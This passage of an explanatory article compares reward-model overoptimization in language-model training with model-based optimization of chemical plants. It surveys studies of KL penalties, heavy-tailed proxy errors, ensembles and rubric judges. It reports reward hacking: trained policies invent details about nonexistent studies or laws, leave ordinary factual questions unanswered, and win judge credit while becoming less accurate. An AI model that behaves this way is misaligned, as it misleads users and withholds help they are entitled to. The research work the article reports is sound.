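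Developers use the scores in two main ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which is now the policy, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the usual training reward as

$$R(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

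where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ the model before training. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time and the policy always gives it, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or 4.6.

### The experiments of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges because human judgments are expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 language models against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

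The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods, and $\beta$, which produces the decline, was smaller for larger proxies. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

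Independent noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall if the noise and the gold score are both normally distributed. The expected gold score then rises steadily with the proxy score, at a rate equal to Smith and Winkler's shrinkage factor, which is always positive. The gold score would be lower than the proxy predicts, but it would not decline. Independent noise with more frequent extreme values can cause a decline, but Gao and colleagues attribute the one they found mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Chan and colleagues' simulated reactor start-ups failed similarly when the software could choose coolant temperatures far outside the recorded range.

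### What newer experiments found

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-$n$ experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. In their theoretical model, the gain cannot exceed

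$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted divergence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true reward and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise this ceiling.

The decline also occurs when a language model acts as a judge and checks answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The training judge's score on a separate test climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points. This resembles training a controller on randomized simulators, since the model is no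 longer rewarded every time it exploits an error in one version of the reward.

In some runs, the gold score levels off instead of declining. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports such a plateau and attributes it to the KL penalty. Even so, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Policies exploited whatever their proxy overrated. Those trained against one proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws or companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained against another left most ordinary factual questions unanswered and typically explained how to look up the answer.

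### What the two problems share

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise. A positive bias corresponds to a favourable error in a plant model.

Average accuracy is a poor guide in both cases. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's accuracy among high-quality answers is what matters. In the adsorption unit of Rebello and colleagues, the error at the chosen operating point was more than twice the average error after the feed change. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that such a gap can arise in reward models because optimization changes which answers they have to score.

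The parallel is based on similar mathematics and similar results. These experiments don't show that a remedy from one field would work in the other.

### A divergence penalty and a trust region

A KL penalty and a trust region both keep the search close to a known starting point, but a trust region limits every move, while a KL penalty depends on an average over outputs. Suppose a policy behaves like the starting model 99% of the time and otherwise gives a kind of answer that the starting model gives once in a million. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.08 nats, less than half that of choosing the better of two samples. A trust region on plant inputs would reject a comparably distant operating point, however rarely the optimizer proposed it.

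A trust region also moves with the plant and changes size according to measured results. The usual KL penalty stays tied to the starting model and doesn't respond to true quality. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping, since the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Ensembles are more alike in the two fields. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two methods, using the lowest score in an ensemble and penalizing disagreement. Both prevented over-optimization in best-of-$n$ sampling, but reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty. Wang and colleagues note that reward models that share pretraining make correlated errors. An ensemble of them can therefore miss an error for the same reason that an ensemble of similar plant surrogates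 can.

### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the starting model and no improvement in its answers.

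The proof raises the probability of scores above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average score. Suppose the starting model exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and let $c = 10$:

| Threshold $t$ | Starting probability | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in $10^9$ | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | one in $10^{18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the same change costs a divergence of about 10 at either threshold, so the penalty still works.

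The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If independent errors have heavy enough tails, keeping only answers above a rising proxy-score cutoff eventually brings average quality back to its starting level. When they tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Because over-optimization still happens, they suspect that real errors depend on quality.

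A different penalty can close the gap. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large changes in probability. In the first row of the table, the order-2 version is 11.5 instead of 0.15. They prove that penalizing Rényi divergence limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In some of their experiments, they made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially.

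### Do bounded physical quantities escape?

Flows, temperatures and purities are bounded, so a plant's profit is too. If a proxy's values lie in a range of width $W$, a standard inequality limits the gain in its average to $W\sqrt{D/2}$ at a divergence of $D$, so proxy profit can't grow without limit while the divergence stays near zero. The plant's bounds limit the predicted profit only if the model's predictions stay within them, and a neural network may predict more product than the feed could supply.

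A model can obey conservation of mass and still be badly wrong. Suppose a plant turns 90% of its raw material into product. The model could predict 100% without violating conservation of mass, but this would overstate revenue by 11%. If the plant had the same profit margin as the vinyl acetate plant, 7.4% of revenue, the error would be one and a half times its profit.

Bounded reward scores don't prevent ordinary over-optimization either. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scaled scores to between 0 and 1 and selected among up to 1,024 answers to each mathematics or multiple-choice question. As the number of answers grew, accuracy under best-of-$n$ typically rose and then fell. Bounding the scores therefore rules out the extreme theoretical case, but probably not the losses that matter to a plant.

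### Human approval is also a proxy

A plant's profit and many of its limits have true values that instruments can measure, with some error. Human ratings measure the goal less directly. Gao and colleagues point out that people may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and that the study's gold model cannot capture this.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric. With a weak training judge, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% to 75% of newly credited criteria late in training. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. Even after training with the strong judge, evaluators using the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete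 but less accurate and less concise.

A plant can have the same fault if its objective counts tonnes and ignores purity. Engineers can correct that by measuring purity and setting a limit on it. Nobody has a complete list of what to measure in answers to open questions, and no conservation law limits how good a bad answer can look. Mathematics and programming are closer to the plant because a program can check many of the results.

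### Which process-control remedies could carry over?

| Remedy in a plant | Counterpart for a language model | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the model to new measurements | Retrain the reward model on the policy's new answers | Experiments: helps, but doesn't eliminate the problem |
| Penalize disagreement in an ensemble | The same | Experiments: helps, but shared errors remain |
| Compare realized with predicted gain | Compare the gain in human ratings with the gain in reward | Argument |
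| Measure the plant's gradients | Rate a few versions of the policy | Argument, and only for a few directions |
| Hold a measured variable at its limit | Control answer length | One experiment: no reduction in over-optimization |
| Interlock on a physical danger | None for general answer quality | Argument |

Retraining the reward model is the remedy with the best evidence. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of it on small models, with a larger reward model doing the labeling instead of people. Over-optimization shrank but persisted, and most methods gained little after the third round. Keeping the data from every round worked best. Retraining may also correct slopes better than two-step RTO does, because each label compares two different answers, while a plant's refit usually uses a single operating point.

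Of the process-optimization methods not yet tested on reward models, the trust-region test looks the most promising. It would accept or reject a training step based on the ratio of gold gain to proxy gain. Wang and colleagues already calculate one minus this ratio. In one of their runs, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600. A test applied to later steps would have found a ratio near zero and returned the policy to an earlier version. With human raters, noise would limit how often developers could run the test. They would need about 2,500 independent comparisons for a 52% preference for the new version to be two standard errors above 50%.

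Measuring the full gradient takes 11 operating points for a plant with ten inputs, so it isn't practical for a language model with millions or billions of parameters. Directional modifier adaptation measures a plant's gradient along only a few chosen directions. Developers could similarly rate versions of a model that differ along a few directions, but they would have to know which directions matter.

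*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model and found the same rise and fall in quality. Correcting for a single measured variable, answer length, did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. Holding a limit works in a plant because the measured variable is the one that matters, whereas length is only one of many features that a proxy can score too highly.
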